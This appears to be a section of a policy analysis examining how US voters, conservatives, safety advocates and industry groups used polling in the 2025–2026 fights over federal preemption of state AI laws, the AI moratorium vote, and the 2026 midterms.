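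Other sponsored polls produced larger numbers by wording questions so that one position was hard to defend. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 71% of Republicans preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, a question that gave respondents a reason to agree.

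In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project polled 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California district. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured doing so. The wording may have encouraged opposition, because "weakening" protection against a catastrophe would be unpopular in any district. The published figures combine voters of all parties, so they can't show what Obernolte's Republican supporters would do.

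The Institute for Family Studies used a more careful method, an experiment on almost 6,200 people. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, combined a national sample with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each respondent considered either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district in 2026, who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centres. Respondents then said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

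Toscano and Stone assigned the candidate's party and policy at random, so the groups who saw each combination were alike on average. Differences between their answers beyond chance therefore came from the party or policy. Toscano and Stone scored each combination by subtracting the percentage who said "less likely" from the percentage who said "more likely".

Liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Preemption had a nearly neutral effect nationally among Republican-aligned voters, whom Toscano and Stone define as Trump voters and conservatives who did not vote in 2024. This agrees with Demand Progress' result. The effect was more negative in the six states with extra interviews, especially Michigan and Louisiana.

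Toscano and Stone grouped the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. In the 17 states where he did best, voters aligned with either party reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported blocking state AI laws. That position did not hurt the candidates in blue or purple states, and Republican-aligned voters in blue states favoured those who held it.

This is the best evidence that preemption could hurt Republicans with their own voters, but the red-state finding needs more support. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after they noticed the gap between local and national results, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. Michigan also fits the pattern poorly, since it is a purple state where Republican-aligned voters reacted especially strongly against preemption.

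The groups were also small, averaging about 170 people. There were 36 of them, one for each combination of three policies, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state. If 60% of a group that size said the policy would affect their vote, the margin of error on the score would be about ±12 points before weighting. The extra interviews probably made some red-state groups larger and their margins smaller.

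Randomisation also can't make people predict their own behaviour accurately. Toscano and Stone say readers should take reported vote shifts "with a grain of salt". A Harris voter who reports being "less likely" to support a Republican may never have considered doing so. A Trump voter may dislike preemption and still prefer the Republican to any Democrat. Respondents in the experiment did not choose between two candidates with positions on taxes, immigration and other issues.

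The Institute for Family Studies opposed preemption and described the results more confidently than they justify. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* states that these voters "will oppose" Republican candidates who push policies to accelerate AI. But on faster permits for data centres, Toscano and Stone themselves found at most "extremely modest" negative effects in red states. They also wrote that no pro-AI position wins votes, although they found that Republican-aligned voters in blue states favoured Republicans who backed preemption.

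Whether voters would act on any of this depends on how much they care about AI compared with other issues. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. Neither question made people choose between AI and issues such as prices or immigration, so they could call all of them important.

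Toscano and Stone came closer to a ranking when they asked registered voters with children at home what worried them about their children's future. AI's effect on job prospects worried 38%, the same share as the country's political direction. More parents worried about health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). These figures cover parents of both parties, and parents' worries don't necessarily decide their votes.

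Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida who opposed a blanket moratorium, told the news site NOTUS in December 2025 that he didn't expect voters to turn against Republicans over state AI regulation. The polls give his view some support, because many voters were undecided and people rarely change their vote over a question they haven't made up their minds about. Nearly a third of Trump voters, for example, had no opinion on putting preemption in the defence bill.

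## How did conservatives, safety advocates and industry use the polls?

Most of those who quoted polls in the 2025 fight over preemption had paid for them. The broadcasters and politicians who led the conservative revolt argued mainly from distrust of technology companies. They said they spoke for Trump's supporters but cited no surveys.

### Who quoted which numbers?

On 25 June 2025, less than a week before the Senate vote, the Institute for Family Studies published its first poll on preemption in an article by Michael Toscano, who directs its technology programme, and Grant Bailey. They acknowledged that senators kept rewriting the provision, but still presented answers about the flat ban as the public's view of it.

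Before the vote, the Tech Oversight Project listed ten reasons why conservatives hated the moratorium, but only two relied on polls. One was the institute's finding that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points, and the other was the Tech Oversight Project's own survey about technology executives courting Trump. The rest quoted people and organisations such as Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who wanted to "let the states experiment", and a group of faith leaders. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, cited his group's poll as the last of three reasons for the Senate to remove the ban, after arguing that it had no place in a budget bill and would leave families without federal protection.

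The institute relied more heavily on polling in the autumn. In September it presented public agreement on AI as a "clear and winning strategy" for Congress and the White House in an opinion piece headed *Perspective* (2025). Its 21 November press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), linked its latest results to Scalise's attempt to use the defence bill. Its article on the survey, *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, included ready-made lines for social media. One of them repeated the institute's mistake about Trump voters by claiming "majorities across parties".

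Toscano gave conservative readers the correct figures in American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), but called 43% against and 25% in favour "overwhelming opposition" and left out the third who were unsure. Toscano argued that Republican leaders had lost touch with Republican voters, but conceded that both sides wanted a federal standard and that opponents of preemption would give up some state powers in return for stronger federal rules. Toscano mainly objected to overriding state laws before those rules existed.

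Democrats also cited polls. Doris Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, used an 80% figure from Gallup in a letter of 26 November opposing the planned executive order, as evidence that Americans rejected the proposal. Gallup had asked about keeping rules for AI safety and data security, but not whether states or the federal government should write them.

AI safety advocates sometimes cited polling without naming a survey. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, said that polling showed the public "overwhelmingly nervous about AI" and both parties in the "70th-percentile" for not being excited about it. He probably meant that about 70% of each party was not excited, but people can be unexcited about AI without wanting new laws. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance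 for Secure AI, explained conservative opposition by pointing to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

### Bannon, Davis and Hawley

Neither Steve Bannon nor Mike Davis cited a survey when they described their campaign against the moratorium to Nguyen for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report in The Verge. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, uses his programme, *War Room*, to urge its audience to put pressure on Republican politicians. Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the conservative Article III Project, accused "AI oligarchs" of wanting to harm children for profit and silence conservatives.

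The figure Davis gave measured activism. He said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. They were not a representative sample of Republicans, but a senator may worry more about 3,000 people who call than about a poll in which a third of Trump voters have no opinion.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among the first senators to oppose the moratorium. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he argued that AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installing a rich and powerful elite. He made this argument on moral and economic grounds, without making any claim about what voters thought.

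The Institute for Family Studies later tested how voters would respond to it. In the survey that also included their candidate experiment, Toscano and Stone showed voters five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names. Of those voters, 44% agreed with Hawley's quotation. Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment had the most agreement, at 60%. A statement about scientific progress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had 38%. David Sacks's statement that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win had 35%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a "moral obligation" had 32%.

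Removing the names stopped people from simply siding with a politician they liked, but it also means we can't tell from the test whether Republicans would follow Hawley or Sacks, who was then Trump's adviser, if they knew who was speaking. The published percentages cover voters of all parties. Hawley's 44% is short of a majority, and the quotations differ in more than their attitude to AI. Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, which even many supporters of light regulation might hesitate to endorse. Sacks's quotation was closer to a policy, and voters agreed with it by 35% to 21%.

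### Industry's case for one national rule

Linda Moore, president of the trade group TechNet, cited polling in an article for the group to argue for the moratorium. She wrote that 76% of voters supported a single national AI policy. That figure came from the end of the June survey, after the one-sided questions. Initial support was 71%.

How Moore used the result matters more than the five extra points. She argued that AI products cross state borders, that small companies cannot afford lawyers to follow dozens of different laws, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. Voters who prefer one set of rules may well find this persuasive, and Demand Progress' poll suggests that Republicans lean toward a single set when offered a federal standard. But the moratorium guaranteed only the pause, not that Congress would write the framework.

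Moore also described it as a moratorium on "new state-level laws", although the House version would also have stopped states from enforcing existing ones. She wrote that a national framework should leave room for states to deal with high-risk uses of AI by consumers. Toscano, too, was willing to trade some state powers for federal rules. The two were therefore closer on the eventual law than their polls suggest, but they disagreed about whether Congress should block the states before it passed federal rules.

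### Did polling defeat the moratorium?

The timing suggests that the institute's poll did not decide the 99–1 vote. Blackburn agreed to the compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June, four days after the poll came out, and abandoned it the next day.

According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night arguing that the compromise might not protect the state laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* traces her reversal to a letter from 130 organisations about the same problem. The compromise spared certain state laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that could have blocked state laws on children's safety. Cruz would not remove those words, so Blackburn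 withdrew.

Davis also persuaded Bannon that Monday to devote the first hour of his programme to the moratorium. Bannon then told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she backed out of the deal. Davis urged Trump's aides to keep the president from endorsing it, and Trump made no statement that night. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the outcome. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, broadly endorsed their account. But Nguyen relied heavily on Bannon and Davis, who had an interest in claiming credit, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

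Republican governors had already made opposition easier for Republican senators. Seventeen signed a letter from Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders that praised Trump's budget bill and his aim of "American AI dominance" but rejected a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. A senator could take the same position and still support Trump on the rest of the bill.

Only a few senators had to change their minds. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium, and with Blackburn's defection the Senate would split 50–50 if every Democrat voted to remove it. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them. Once the moratorium was likely to lose and Trump had not defended it, other Republicans had little to gain by voting to keep it. Tillis cast the only vote against removal, but probably not because he supported preemption. He was opposing all amendments on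 principle, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*.

Neither Nguyen nor Transformer lists polling among the causes. Polling may have helped indirectly by convincing senators that the callers were not a fringe, but there is no direct evidence of that. The legal objection and the organised pressure fit the timing better.

The vote was also a doubtful victory for the AI safety groups that had joined the campaign. Transformer argued that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed, because Blackburn was willing to compromise when she thought laws on children and creators would survive. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risks, thought such risks had almost nothing to do with the result. Republican voters told pollsters they wanted advanced models tested, but the Senate had not voted on testing.

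### The warnings of December 2025

Opponents of preemption also failed to stop the executive order. Their open letter, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, urged Trump not to sign it and to "hear the American people". He signed it, though the order included the exception for state laws on child safety.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that the order defied voters in both red and blue states. It cited a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved, which counts against preemption. It also cited a Navigator Research poll showing strong support for more regulation, but people who want more regulation may still want it to come from the federal government.

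That month Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, warned the party's leaders in Congress in a memo not to alienate voters by siding with a "historically unpopular tech industry". Fay called preemption "politically fraught" and advised them to hold off, according to NOTUS, which obtained the memo. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a right-wing think tank, also expected Democrats to benefit from a backlash against AI.

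In a memo on 18 December, FabrizioWard, the firm of Trump's longtime pollster Tony Fabrizio, instead urged Republicans to support national standards that protect children from AI. Mediaite's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026* describes the memo, in which the firm also called the case for state-by-state regulation "the minority view". In the firm's poll of 1,000 registered voters, more than 80% supported a national law requiring AI companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risks to minors.

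The two memos agreed that Republicans should not look like defenders of the technology industry, but Fay wanted them to leave state laws alone and FabrizioWard wanted them to pass a federal law. A Republican could follow both by supporting a federal minimum that states may exceed. The 80% that FabrizioWard reported doesn't show that voters would reject that option, because voters can want a national law to protect children and still want to keep stricter state laws.

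FabrizioWard also claimed that these policies could turn the Republicans' seven-point deficit in the race for Congress into a 13-point lead. That 20-point swing would require one voter in ten to switch from the Democrats to the Republicans, or one in five to move from undecided to Republican. Few issues move that many voters in a real campaign, where the other party can adopt the same policy. The memo is better evidence that voters support protecting children than that the issue would have won Republicans the midterms.

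Several House Republicans said they weren't thinking about the electoral effect. "I don't really care about the politics," Clay Higgins of Louisiana told NOTUS, while defending the states as places to experiment. Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but was open to a role for the states.

### The letter from Trump's allies

In 2026 the Institute for Family Studies began using polls to support a government review of advanced AI models before release, which Trump's White House advisers were considering. On 7 May the institute and YouGov asked 1,000 people about the idea. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported it. Trump's name probably accounts for part of that gap, because the two groups were about equally supportive when the institute asked about safety testing without presenting it as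 a White House policy.

Daniel Cochrane, a senior fellow at the institute, soon cited the poll on Bannon's *War Room*, saying that 82% of Americans supported mandatory safeguards. Bannon did not quote the survey himself. The institute promoted the clip as *Americans Back AI Protections* (2026).

That same week, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, Steinhauser and the conservative activist Amy Kremer, signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. In the passages that appear in Axios' *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, the signatories compare AI to nuclear systems and aviation, object to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, and appeal to national security and "America First". Those passages contain no polling.

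Within days, Trump pulled out of signing an order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Fortune noted that repeated polls had found that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs. Here the president gave more weight to the industry than to the polls or some of his most loyal supporters.

Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June Blackburn was leading talks on a deal that would override some state AI laws in return for measures to protect children online and combat deepfakes. The deal resembles the trade she had tried to make with Cruz a year earlier. Those priorities explain her conduct in both years better than polls on preemption do.

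### Did candidates pay for their stance in the midterms?

The November 2026 elections gave some Republicans reason to regret supporting the AI industry, but the clearest evidence concerns data centres. Opponents of their development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also campaigned against data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

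Leading the Future is an industry-funded network that wants national AI rules to override state laws. Political committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

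But in the closest races, most Republicans supported by Leading the Future or by Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better. A strong year for Democrats is a simpler explanation. The industry may have expected trouble, since *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October.

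Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost. Showing that their stance lost them votes would require comparing them with Republicans in similar districts who were more sceptical of AI. Republicans in Congress leaned towards supporting data centres on average, so many of the winners may have had similar records.

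CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, while Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both can be true, because a voter can count many issues as major factors and still decide on prices or on Trump. The CBS exit polls also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre being built in their area, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.
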